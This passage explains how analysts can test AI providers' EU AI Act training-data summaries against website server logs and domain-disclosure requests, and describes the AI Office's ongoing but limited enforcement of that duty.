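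The best protection against a misleading summary is to check it against records the provider doesn't control, such as website owners' server logs. If the logs show that a company's crawler took thousands of pages from a site, the owner can look for the crawler's name in the summary, and for the site in the list of domains if there is one. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. Several site owners could send the same request and compare the answers with their logs. The recommendation is voluntary, so a refusal is not a breach, but a false answer would be very useful evidence for an analyst.

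The last mistake is to treat a regulator's silence as approval. The Commission had announced no fine over training summaries by early December, but the AI Accountability Lab notes that the AI Office is investigating compliance with this duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement activities, so some of the work is not public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, which is a reason to expect delay whatever the summaries contain.

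Under the Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check work by work what the provider used for training. If the office closed a case in a provider's favour, an analyst could therefore upgrade the verdict on the summary's detail, but the verdict on its accuracy would stay "unknown".
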